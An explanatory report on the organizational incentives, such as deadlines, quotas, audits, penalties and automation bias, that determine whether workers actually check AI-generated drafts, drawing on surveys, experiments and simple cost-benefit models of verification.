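# Organizational incentives that determine whether AI outputs get checked

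## What it means to check AI output, and how often people do

Many people now begin a piece of work with something an AI system has written, such as a draft report, computer code, a legal brief or a reply to a patient. Their employers usually expect them to check it before anyone uses it, but sometimes they do not, or they check it and miss a mistake. *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) recounts how the consulting firm Deloitte Australia apologised in October 2025 for a report to the Australian government, priced at A$440,000, that contained several AI-generated errors.

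Whether a person checks AI output depends partly on the person, partly on the tool, and partly on organizational incentives, which are the conditions the employer sets. These conditions are how much time the job allows, how likely it is that someone will review the work later, what happens to a person who misses an error, who is accountable for the result, and whether anyone ever discovers the errors. Before asking how strongly these incentives affect checking, we need to know what counts as a check and how often people do it.

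### Checking, approval, proofreading and trust

Suppose an AI system drafts a ten-page report on a retailer from the retailer's accounts, and an analyst at an investment firm has to sign it off. On page six, the draft gives last year's sales growth as 14%, but the accounts show 4%. The analyst reads the draft through, fixes two clumsy sentences and signs.

She has proofread the report, looking for faults visible on the page. She has also approved it, which means recording permission for an output or action to go ahead, whether or not anyone has checked it. But she has not checked it. Checking, or verification, means comparing an AI output with independent evidence closely enough to find an error if there is one. Comparing the figure with the sales line in the accounts would have been a check, even if the figure had turned out to be right. Asking the AI system whether it was sure about the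 14% would not count, because its answer is not independent of the draft.

An experiment on AI reviewers (models that review other models' drafts) shows that reading alone catches few wrong numbers. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which the model Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed drafts about companies' financial statements, 25 of which contained errors. Its only tool was a lookup that showed one line of one company's statement. It caught none of the defective drafts with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. A person who knows the company might suspect a wrong figure that a model would accept, but a plausible wrong figure generally looks just like a right one.

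There is no general rule for how close a comparison has to be, which is part of what makes checking unattractive work. In *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026), Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at the Georgia Institute of Technology, points out that people usually know when something they are making is done. A checker can't tell when she is done, because she doesn't know whether an error exists, where it might be or what it would look like.

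Omissions are even harder to catch. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal work, contrasts an invented citation, which a lawyer can look up in a database, with a controlling precedent that the draft never mentions. Nothing in the draft points to the missing precedent, so the lawyer can find it only by redoing the research. The analyst would have to do the same to find a lawsuit against the retailer that the draft left out. The effort a check takes therefore depends on the kind of error, ranging from a minute with the accounts to most of the labour that the AI system was meant to save.

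*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) treats trust as an attitude towards a system and reliance as observable behaviour, namely whether a person takes up the system's advice. Reliance is appropriate when the person can tell correct advice from incorrect and acts accordingly. A person's behaviour may not match their level of trust. Our analyst may distrust the AI system and sign anyway because it is nearly six o'clock, while a colleague who trusts it may open the accounts every time because the firm requires it.

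The same terms apply to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as running commands or sending messages, to complete a task. Many organizations put a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an AI output or action before it takes effect. Escalation means passing an agent's proposed action to a person for a decision. That person is a reviewer, like the analyst, because the employer expects them to check the action before the agent takes it. A high approval rate for an agent's actions does not show how many of them the reviewer examined, just as a signature on the retail report does not show that anyone opened the accounts.

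### How an error gets through

The 14% can reach the client in three ways. The analyst may never open the accounts. She may open them but miss the discrepancy, because she is tired or reads the wrong year's column. Or she may see the 4% and leave the 14% in, perhaps because she assumes the AI system had a newer filing or because a correction would delay the report.

Incentives mainly affect whether the reviewer opens the accounts at all, since that is a decision about how to spend effort. Whether she notices an error depends more on her skill, her attention and how conspicuous the error is, and a bonus would not teach her to read a balance sheet. If she lets a known discrepancy pass to avoid delaying the report, her employer could change that incentive, but if she defers because she thinks the machine knows better, she would need something other than a reward.

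The catch rate is the share of errors put before a reviewer that the reviewer finds and stops. It is the same whichever of these things happened, so a firm that learns its analysts stop only a third of wrong figures knows it has a problem but not whether to change the deadlines or the training.

### Automation bias

Psychologists have studied a large part of this trouble as automation bias, which means using a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. The idea comes from aviation. In *Automation*, a report on research for NASA, Skitka describes two kinds of error that automation bias produces. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid, either without checking it against other available information or despite information that contradicts it.

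*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two forms of the bias. In weak automation bias, people follow the system (or its silence) without consulting contradicting evidence within easy reach, as when an analyst never opens the accounts. Jovchevski and colleagues consider this close to negligence. In strong automation bias, people know of the contradicting evidence and follow the system anyway, as when an analyst sees that the accounts contradict the system but decides the system must be right. They call this deference, because the operator gives the system's output more authority than it deserves.

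Under their definition, a person shows bias only if contradicting evidence was available to them. They add that errors people make under an unreasonable workload can fall outside the definition. An analyst who has to sign forty reports before noon may behave exactly like a biased one, but because of the workload. This matters for the study of incentives because an employer who attributes unchecked work to human psychology may have overlooked the effect of the schedule.

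Skitka's baseline experiment shows how large the effect can be when the contradicting evidence is in plain view. Eighty undergraduates, who took part as a course requirement, completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button as they passed points on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Skitka told them that the aid was not completely reliable and that all the other instruments were always accurate.

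The flights contained 100 events, and the aid gave no prompt for six of them. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it, who had to watch the instruments themselves, missed 0.18. For six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of these wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

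The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. It was right about 94% of the time, but they put the figure at only about 82%. This suggests that teaching people to be sceptical may not be enough to get them to check.

Students with the aid scored better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, they averaged about 11 more correct responses than the unaided group. By subtraction, on the 12 events where the aid failed, the aided students got fewer than six right and the unaided students nearly all twelve. An employer who looked only at the total would correctly conclude that the aid had helped, but would not see that the aided students' errors were concentrated in the events where it failed.

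The counts don't show whether the students neglected the gauges or saw them and followed the aid anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues report a clue from other work by Skitka's group. Belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted whether people would follow a wrong recommendation when all the relevant data were easy to see. Skitka and her co-workers argued that attention and effort mattered far more than belief when information was harder to get. Most checking at work is of this harder kind, because someone has to find the accounts, open them and locate the line. An employer's time limits and rewards can plausibly change how much effort people put into this.

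Students using a joystick are very different from paid professionals, but pilots also followed faulty automated advice in an early study by Mosier and colleagues, which is described in the Delft paper. During a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist told the crew to shut down the wrong engine, and three quarters of the pilots did so. With a traditional checklist, a quarter made the same mistake.

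### Measuring whether people check

Checking leaves few traces, so researchers measure it indirectly. The easiest method is to ask people whether they check. Other methods are to time people, log which sources they open, count their edits, or give them work containing known errors and see which ones they catch.

Time spent on AI output is easy to record, but it is an ambiguous measure of checking. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* includes a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues of 10,679 replies to patients' messages, in which some physicians had access to AI drafts. Those physicians spent significantly longer reading and no less time replying, and their replies were longer. They may have spent the extra reading time checking the drafts, or they may just have had more text to read.

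Edits are also a weak measure of checking. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that studies of AI-drafted replies commonly measure message length and edit distance, which is how far the sent text departs from the draft. In real clinics, nearly all drafts needed some editing before clinicians sent them. But a clinician can make a message warmer without verifying a dose, and one who verifies everything and finds it correct leaves no edits. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), novices revised AI-written descriptions of videos and could compare them with the videos. One of 13 editors corrected a draft that gave an instruction to turn a piece of paper 45 degrees where the video showed a turn of 90.

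A log of sources opened measures checking more directly, because the analyst's check starts with opening the accounts. Researchers can also use logs to find out what makes people or machines check fewer sources. *Counting the Bandages* found that an AI reviewer made about seven fewer lookups when it was told that the error rate was 3%, though it was really 30%. The result doesn't show whether human reviewers would respond as strongly. A log also doesn't record whether someone who opened a page read the right line.

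The most direct measure is the catch rate on planted errors, because the researcher knows what there was to find. These are errors deliberately added to the work, and employers can also use them as a management tool. But planted errors may be more frequent or more obvious than natural ones, people may behave differently when they know they are in a study, and the catch rate alone can't explain why a reviewer missed an error. Combining planted errors with a log of the sources reviewers open would work much better, since it could distinguish reviewers who never checked from those who checked and missed the error.

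### What workers report

Most published figures on checking come from surveys, the weakest of these measures. The largest is a representative survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, which the University of Melbourne carried out with the accounting firm KPMG. In it, Lockey and Gillespie found that 66% of employees who use AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* adds that 56% had made mistakes in their work because of AI. The fieldwork began in November 2024, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, so the answers concern AI systems much weaker than today's.

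The 66% is a share of people, not outputs, and as worded it groups someone who skipped a single check with someone who never checks anything. The full report, University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), also includes workers' answers about how often they check, which are compatible with the 66% but look much less alarming. Roughly half of workers said they verify the accuracy of AI output most of the time or always, and only about one in twenty said they never do.

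Answers also vary a lot between countries. University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI China snapshot* (2025) reports that 78% of respondents had relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, while the companion *Trust, attitudes and use of AI New Zealand snapshot* (2025) reports 51%. The gap may partly reflect differences in how often people check output, how much they use AI, or how readily they admit to a lapse.

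Commercial surveys widen the range further. In Resume Now's *AI Oversight Gap Report*, which covers just over 1,000 employed Americans, 35% said they rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it. Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI but Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026) reports an Omni Calculator survey of more than 400 engineering professionals and students, in which nearly nine in ten said they verify outputs first. Engineers may well be more careful than other people, but Omni Calculator also publishes online calculators and so has some commercial interest in reporting that engineers double-check AI calculations. CNBC and SurveyMonkey's *Q3 2026 Quarterly AI & Jobs Survey* (2026) has the headline finding that workers show "no signs of overreliance", based on answers such as the 6% of AI users who said they turn to AI first when they face a task. That figure shows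 when people consult AI, but not what they do with the answer.

There are deeper reasons to distrust all of these numbers. "Review" and "verify" mean different things to different respondents, and the analyst who read her ten pages and fixed two sentences could say in good faith that she had reviewed the draft. People also cannot report errors they never noticed. Some may not answer candidly, since Lockey and Gillespie found that 61% of employees had avoided revealing when they used AI. If embarrassment affects the answers, the true rate of unchecked use is probably higher than reported, though nobody can tell by how much.

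In a model of the Melbourne data, responsible governance by the employer, such as monitoring AI systems and making someone accountable for their use, weakly predicted more "critical engagement" with AI, a group of habits that includes verifying output (coefficient 0.11). AI literacy was the strongest predictor (0.41), while trust in AI at work predicted less critical engagement (−0.24). Because the same workers described both their employers and their own habits on a single questionnaire, even the weak link with governance may partly reflect some workers' tendency to answer favourably about both.

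### What professionals catch

There is less behavioural evidence on professionals, and it is more worrying. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each image came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

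Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For those with moderate experience, the figures were 81.3% and 24.8%. Even the most experienced got fewer than half right after a wrong suggestion (45.5%, against 82.3% after a correct one).

Every one of these radiologists could have truthfully said in a survey that they reviewed the AI system's output, since their job was to grade the image in front of them. For the same reason, the experiment bears less on incentives than its numbers might suggest. The result fits better with radiologists not seeing the error, or deferring to the suggestion, than with nobody looking, though some may have looked less carefully once they had a suggestion to rely on. The setting was also artificial. No real AI tool was involved, and a hospital probably would not tolerate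 one wrong suggestion in every three or four for long.

Records from real clinics suggest that professionals filter out some AI errors. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) applied an automated error-finder to AI drafts for 1,570 patient messages. Clinicians had used 132 of the drafts, which contained an average of 0.27 errors each, compared with 0.69 in the drafts they discarded. Clinicians may have read the drafts and thrown out the bad ones, or they may have kept drafts mainly for simple questions, where there is less to get wrong. A few subtle faults, mostly omissions like the lawyer's missing precedent, were slightly more common in the used drafts. For example, failure to say that the patient needed more urgent care was 1.1 percentage points more common. The errors were counted in the drafts, so clinicians may have fixed some before sending the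 messages.

Few studies have yet looked directly at checking at work. Raees and Papangelis began with 729 search results on human reliance on AI and ended with 22 papers that measured appropriate reliance objectively. In 20 of those, the participants were novices. In *Do Employees Double-Check AI?*, Chang-Chien, Shen and Perdana (2026) observe that researchers have mostly studied whether people adopt AI, keep using it and trust it, and have rarely studied what they do after receiving its output. To study this, they have designed an experiment in which participants work on a literature review containing fabricated citations, under more or less time pressure, while system logs record whether they verify anything.

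## What a reviewer gains and loses by checking

Checking costs the reviewer time and effort, while most of the benefit usually goes to someone else. Suppose that the analyst with the retail report cares only about her own interests. A check helps her only if the draft contains an error, the check would find it, and someone would otherwise have discovered the error later and blamed her. She will therefore check when

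p × d × t × L > c

| Term | Meaning | What the employer can change |
|---|---|---|
| p | The chance, as the reviewer sees it, that the output contains an error | The AI tool, and what reviewers know about its error rate |
| d | The chance that a check finds the error | Training, and access to the evidence |
| t | The chance that someone later discovers a missed error and traces it to the reviewer | Audits, such as call centres' sampling of recorded calls, and records of who approved what |
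| L | What the reviewer loses if that happens | Penalties and bonuses |
| c | What the check costs the reviewer | Deadlines, quotas, and tools that make the evidence easier to reach |

The left side minus c is her private return to checking.

What the analyst gains and loses by checking can be measured in minutes of her time. Suppose she thinks there is a 3% chance of a serious error in the draft, a check would find it 70% of the time, and a missed error has a 20% chance of being traced to her. If it is, the trouble is as bad for her as losing a 40-hour week, or 2,400 minutes. Multiplying these gives an expected saving of about 10 minutes, so she will do the check if it takes less time than that.

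Now suppose each error that reaches a client costs the firm the equivalent of 24,000 minutes in refunds and lost business. The firm bears this cost whether or not anyone works out who signed the report, so its calculation doesn't include t. The same check is worth 504 minutes (more than eight hours) to the firm, fifty times what it is worth to the analyst. A factor of five arises because some errors are never traced to her, and a factor of ten because she loses less than the firm when one is.

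If a better AI system cuts the chance of an error to 0.3%, the times fall to about 1 minute for the analyst and 50 minutes for the firm. The ratio is the same, but in one minute she can compare only a single figure with the accounts, while the firm would still like her to spend most of an hour checking.

Because the terms multiply, a thorough audit achieves nothing unless errors have consequences for the reviewer, and even a severe penalty is useless if nobody discovers the errors. The reviewer's beliefs matter more than the facts, so an audit programme she has never heard of will not change what she does.

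The inequality leaves out any reward for the check itself. If the firm could see that the reviewer had opened the accounts and paid her for it, that payment would be added to the left side. Unlike every other term there, it would not shrink as the AI improved.

### A model of delegating and checking

The inequality covers only the case where the AI has already done the work. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) also models the earlier choice of whether to delegate. A worker either does a task herself or delegates it to an AI system and decides how much effort to put into checking the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself. She picks whatever gives her the best balance of success, failure and effort.

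Her checking decision depends on what Huang and colleagues call the verification surplus function, which is the benefit of checking minus its cost at each level of effort, s. In slightly simplified notation, it is

surplus(s) = (1 − a) × (S × w − K) × φ(s) − C(s)

Here a is the AI's accuracy, w is the worker's accuracy, and K is her cost of doing the task herself. S is her stake, meaning what she gains from success plus what she loses from failure. φ(s) is the chance that effort s finds an error, and C(s) is her cost of that effort.

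This is close to the simple inequality. The AI's error rate, 1 − a, corresponds to p, φ(s) to d, and C(s) to c. The middle bracket replaces t × L and includes two things the inequality ignores, the extra work that finding an error creates for her and the chance that her own version is wrong too. Effort also has diminishing returns in the model, since the first few minutes of checking find more errors than the next few.

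In their main example, Huang and colleagues set the worker's stake at 14, her accuracy at 75% and the AI's accuracy at 65%. If doing the task herself costs her 2.5, her expected net gain from doing it is 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8. Multiplying this by the AI's 35% error rate gives 2.8. The first bit of checking effort costs 1 per unit and finds errors at a rate of 2α, where α is her checking ability on a scale from 0 to 1. Checking is therefore worth starting only if 2.8 × 2α exceeds 1, so α must be above about 0.18.

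If the AI's accuracy rises to 95%, the 2.8 becomes 0.4 and the threshold becomes 1.25. That is above the top of the ability scale, so nobody checks.

That may not be a disaster. With the 65% AI, a worker of ability 0.5 would find about 40% of the errors and raise overall accuracy to about 76%, which is much worse than a 95% AI with no checking. But the institution would still want someone to look for the remaining errors, because its stake in the example is 26 and it bears only 30% of the worker's effort cost. By the same arithmetic, it would gain from checking by anyone with an ability above 0.16.

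The model also produces abrupt switches. The worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of work she delegates, so she delegates either everything or nothing. If she is a weak checker, she switches to unchecked delegation once the burden of doing the task herself exceeds 1.4. At exactly 1.4, her payoff is the same either way, but unchecked delegation lowers accuracy from 75% to 65% and reduces the value the institution gets from her work from about 7.1 to 4.9.

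A better AI system can therefore make results worse. If its accuracy rises from 65% to 70%, the switching point falls from 1.4 to 0.7. Weak checkers whose costs lie between those figures then stop doing the work themselves, which they got 75% right, and pass on unchecked AI work that is 70% right.

In the model, workers who already delegate start with no checking and check gradually more as ability rises past the threshold. The model's sudden jumps are between doing the work and delegating it, and they depend on the straight-line assumption. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that grows at an increasing rate as the worker delegates more, some workers delegate only part of their work and the jump becomes a gradual change.

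In this model, the effect of a reward depends on the worker's ability. If the institution gives a worker with a task cost of 2.5 an extra unit for each success, out of its own benefit, the ability she needs to start checking falls from about 0.18 to 0.16. A worker with an ability of 0.17 therefore starts to check. One with an ability of 0.10 collects the extra pay but still doesn't check, and one with an ability of 0.60, who was already checking, checks a little more. The institution pays all of them, so it can lose money on some workers while improving the behaviour of others.

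Paying for checking itself works better, if the institution can observe the checking. A reward of 0.2 per unit of effort lowers the threshold to about 0.14, and Huang and colleagues find that it shrinks the range of workers whose results AI makes worse. With a 95% accurate AI, though, the same reward only lowers the threshold to 1.0, the top of the scale. The reward would have to be much larger to get ordinary workers to check an AI that reliable.

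Huang and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate the model, not to describe any real workplace. They also show how to fit the model to data, using one clinician's readings of 38 medical cases. The clinician alone got 17 completely right, and the AI alone got 14. With the AI, the clinician got 15 completely right and spent about a third less time. From these results, the model implies that the clinician found only about 9% of the AI's errors and would do better working alone. But a difference of two cases could easily be chance, and Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration, not a test.

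### Better AI and less effort

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports an earlier field experiment that tested part of this logic on professionals. It starts from a simple model in which a recruiter can either follow an AI recommendation or make an effort to find out the truth. The recruiter makes that effort only when the recommendation leaves enough doubt. A more accurate AI leaves doubt less often, so the recruiter makes less effort, and the combined result can be worse than with a less accurate AI.

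Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to assess 44 job applications each for a software engineering post. They judged only whether each candidate's mathematical ability was above a certain level. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so the right answers were known. Some recruiters had no AI, while others had AI recommendations that were about 75% accurate, about 85% accurate or perfect. Those with AI read in the instructions how accurate it was, and they had some practice rounds with feedback. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, which averaged about $40, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

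In the 32 applications that counted, recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI followed its advice more often and spent less time on each application than those with the 75%-accurate AI. They also clicked on fewer parts of each application, though this difference was less clear. These results fit the inequality well, because the more accurate AI cuts the chance of an error from 25% to 15%, which reduces the private value of a check by two fifths if nothing else changes.

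Recruiters with the better AI also made less accurate assessments. The paper takes its title from this result, but the evidence for it is weaker. The gap was statistically significant when Dell'Acqua combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence into a ten-point scale, but not when he scored decisions only as right or wrong. Recruiters with either AI did better on average than those with none. An employer could reasonably conclude that a better tool will reduce effort, but buying a worse one for that reason would be rash.

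The inequality does not explain why recruiters with the 75% AI spent more time on each application than those with no AI. Perhaps they looked again when they disagreed with a recommendation. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit of the weaker AI, which makes sense if they were better able to tell when it was wrong.

The AI in this experiment was a set of purpose-built prediction algorithms, and even the better one was wrong about one time in seven. The results show whether effort rises or falls as accuracy improves, but not how much checking remains when the error rate is one in a hundred or one in a thousand.

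### Making a check cheaper

An employer can also make checking easier. AI systems often explain their answers, and many researchers hoped that these explanations would help people notice mistakes. In early experiments, however, people accepted wrong answers just as often with an explanation as without one. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed that the explanations in those experiments took about as much effort to check as the original task, and that an explanation should help only if it makes checking easier.

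In one experiment, online participants had to pick the real exit of a maze from four options, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw a highlighted path leading to it, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The highlighted path made no detectable difference in small and medium mazes, but in the largest, a 50-by-50 grid, it clearly reduced how often people accepted wrong answers. Small mazes are easy to solve without help, so the path saves little effort. In a huge maze, checking whether a line crosses a wall is much less tedious than tracing a route. The benefit disappeared when the researchers replaced the line with written directions ("left, up, right" and so on), which took nearly as much work to follow as solving the maze.

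In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 participants who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. People had no special attachment to the AI's suggestion once its mistake was obvious.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also varied the reward. They gave 114 people a set of the largest mazes, half with a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer and half with a bonus of 50 cents. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was higher. The highlighted path had a larger effect than the bonus (2.47 against 0.93 on the scale of the researchers' statistical models). A larger bonus might have closed that gap, but the comparison suggests that an employer should look at how hard checking is before deciding that reviewers need stronger incentives.

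Explanations work unusually well for mazes because the participant can compare the path with the walls, which do not depend on the AI. Many explanations from a language model are just more text from the same source. A link to the right line in the accounts would make the analyst's check easier, while a fluent paragraph about why sales had grown would only give her more to read.

Later research broadly supports this distinction. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased people's trust in both correct and incorrect AI answers. Clickable sources, however, made people more likely to rely on correct answers and less likely to accept incorrect ones.

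In the mazes without a highlighted path, people accepted more wrong answers when the task was harder. But Welzel and Vincent also cite an experiment by Toker and Akgun in which people used less AI-generated content as tasks demanded more complex thinking. The two results may be compatible, because someone can copy less from an AI without catching more of its mistakes. Even so, difficulty seems to affect more than the effort of checking.

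### Do people respond to the payoffs?

The theory assumes that people change how carefully they check when the payoffs change. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, report three experiments with 1,372 participants that bear on this. Each person answered seven short reasoning puzzles, chosen because each has a tempting wrong answer and a correct one that takes some thought. Most could consult or ignore a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one, with a confident explanation, on others.

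The first study measured behaviour without special incentives. People with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those who had it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% right when its answer was wrong, including puzzles on which they never consulted it. Shaw and Nave call this pattern of adopting the AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender".

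In the third study, some participants earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They still accepted most of the chatbot's wrong answers, but they rejected 42.3% of them, compared with 20.0% for participants with neither pay nor feedback. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so the higher rejection rate did not come from distrusting the chatbot in general.

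The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the money. Feedback alone might have been enough, because it let people discover that the chatbot was wrong about half the time. In the inequality, the money raised L, while the feedback raised p and ensured that every mistake would be revealed. People also tried harder in general. The share of puzzles they solved without the chatbot was 64.2% with pay and feedback and 42.4% with neither.

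The payoffs were tiny, so the remaining acceptance doesn't show that people are largely indifferent to them. For a participant who knows that the chatbot is wrong half the time and has a 64% chance of solving the puzzle alone, working it out is worth 0.5 × 0.64 × 20 cents, or about 6 cents, plus something for the lottery. At $12 an hour, the rate that Vasconcelos and colleagues paid people on the same recruitment site, 6 cents is the pay for about 19 seconds. Someone who needed a minute to solve the puzzle could sensibly have accepted the chatbot's answer. Only an experiment with much higher stakes could distinguish people who weigh the payoffs carefully from people who hardly notice them.

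The second study tested time pressure by giving some participants 30 seconds for each puzzle and the rest no limit. Among those who consulted the chatbot, the timer did not increase the rate of accepting wrong answers, which was 74.6% without a timer and 72.3% with one. An increase would be expected if a deadline makes checking harder. The timer did reduce overall accuracy, from 51.9% to 38.9% correct on puzzles where the chatbot was available.

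Yet when Shaw and Nave pooled the three studies, they reported that time pressure increased cognitive surrender. This contradicts the earlier finding less than it seems to, because the pooled analysis compared following the chatbot's wrong answer with rejecting it and then solving the puzzle correctly. Under time pressure, people rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle in 6.2% of cases, down about 12 percentage points. They rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in 13.8% of cases, up about 8 points. Much of the change came from people failing to find the right answer after rejecting the wrong one. The estimate was also very imprecise, with a plausible range from barely any increase in the odds to odds nearly ten times as high.

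Solving a puzzle in half a minute is very different from reviewing reports against a deadline. Many participants also accepted the wrong answer without a time limit, which limited how much a timer could increase errors.

### Habit, trust, attention and conscience

Whether people check, and how carefully, may have little to do with what they gain or lose by it. An employer needs to know the reasons, because each calls for a different remedy.

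A reviewer may check or skip a report out of habit, because that is what she did with the last fifty. If so, a new bonus or audit would take a while to have any effect. Participants in the maze experiment did respond when their bonus changed halfway through, which is some evidence against habit, but they had been doing the task for only a few minutes. Habits are more likely to form over months in which the AI is nearly always right, and none of these experiments lasted longer than a single session or a short job.

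Trust in AI is better documented. In the first of Shaw and Nave's studies, participants whose trust score was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer from the chatbot. But they filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so their responses may partly reflect how they had just used the chatbot.

If the analyst trusts the AI because she thinks it makes few mistakes, the inequality already includes her trust as a low value of p, and telling her the true error rate could change that value. This is less likely to work if she has strong automation bias and defers to the AI even against evidence in front of her.

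Limited attention is a more basic problem, because the inequality assumes that the reviewer considers whether to check. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave describes people who adopt an AI's decision as their own "without recognizing the transfer has occurred". Consistent with this, access to the chatbot in the first study raised people's confidence in their answers by 11.7 percentage points, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. An analyst who already feels sure of the 14% has no reason to ask whether ten minutes with the accounts would be worthwhile. A prompt that showed her the figure beside its source might help more than a penalty.

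Professional conscience works in the other direction. Some people check carefully because they would hate to let an error through, even if nobody ever found out. We can add this to the inequality as a personal cost, M, which the reviewer bears whenever she realises or suspects that she has let an error through, whether or not anyone traces it to her. If for simplicity she bears it for every missed error, she checks when

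p × d × (t × L + M) > c

Suppose the analyst would give up 600 minutes of her time to avoid passing on a serious error. At the original 3% chance of an error, she would be willing to check for up to about 23 minutes instead of about 10. Unlike a penalty, conscience gives her a reason to check even if nobody would discover the mistake.

Adding terms like this risks making the inequality fit any behaviour and so explain nothing, because M could be set large enough for people who check and small enough for people who don't. The inequality is useful mainly for predicting what happens when an employer changes one term and leaves the others alone. The maze bonuses are a fair test of such a prediction, but Shaw and Nave's third study is not, because it combined pay and feedback.

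Some behaviour is hard to explain by payoffs. Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the perfect AI had been told in their instructions how accurate it was, and following it every time would have earned them the highest bonus for the least work. They still overruled it on some applications, and the experienced recruiters did worse with it than the inexperienced ones. They may not have believed the instructions, or they may have been used to making up their own minds about candidates and seen that as their job.

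## Time pressure and output targets

The burden of a check, c, depends on what else the reviewer could do with the time. Spending ten minutes checking the accounts may only bore an analyst a little on a quiet afternoon, but it would make her miss the deadline if her report were due in five minutes. An employer can therefore change c a great deal without changing the check itself.

### Deadlines, quotas, backlogs and fatigue

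A deadline applies to a single item. A check has little downside if it fits into the time left, but a much larger one if it makes the item late. If an analyst receives the draft of a retail report at 5:45 and must deliver it by 6:00, she has time for a 10-minute check but not a 20-minute one. Her employer could easily make room for the longer check by sending her the draft earlier or letting her deliver late when a figure looks odd.

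Suppose a worker needs 40 minutes to finish a report without checking it and 50 minutes with a check. In an eight-hour day, she can finish 12 unchecked reports or nine to ten checked ones. If her quota is 12, every check puts her further behind, and moving the deadline for one report won't help because the quota covers all of them. For her to check reports and still meet the quota, her employer would have to lower it or count checks as part of her output.

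A backlog builds when drafts arrive faster than reviewers can check them, even if nobody has set a quota. Each careful check then makes the remaining drafts wait longer. Extending deadlines only lets the queue grow, so the employer needs fewer drafts, more reviewers, or a rule about which drafts to check first.

Fatigue makes checking take more effort as well as more time. At the end of a long day, an analyst might have a free hour and still not open the accounts she needs for a check. Taking breaks or checking in the morning would help her more than a lower quota.

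### When AI multiplies the volume

AI makes backlogs more likely because it speeds up drafting far more than it speeds up human checking. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives a formula for the share of output that an organization can check:

φ = min{1, m + (1 − m) × V / (κ × G)}

Here G is the number of outputs, V is the human capacity for checking, which is fixed in the short run, κ is how much of that capacity each output needs, and m is the share of checking that software can do at any volume. The "min" keeps φ from exceeding 1 when there is spare capacity.

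Suppose the analyst's firm has 40 hours a week for checking, and its AI system drafts 80 reports a week. Software does a fifth of the checking, such as comparing totals with the accounts, and the rest takes an analyst one hour per report. The analysts have time for half the reports, so the share of checking that gets done is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the AI system drafts 160 reports instead, the share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. Gan's illustration uses the same proportions. If software could do all the checking, the share would stay at 1 however many reports there were.

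The analysts still check 40 reports a week, but the number they don't check has risen from 40 to 120. If 3% of drafts contain a serious error, an average of 3.6 unchecked reports a week now contain one, up from 1.2, though the software may catch some of them. The AI system's error rate would have to fall to 1% to bring that number back to 1.2. The formula describes only capacity. As Gan points out, it doesn't cover how often unchecked output is wrong or how reviewers divide their attention.

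If the firm told its analysts to spread their time across all 160 reports, they would have 15 minutes for each check instead of the hour it needs. The analysts would still sign every report, but their checks would be much shallower. A bonus for careful work would achieve little, because the analysts lack time, not motivation.

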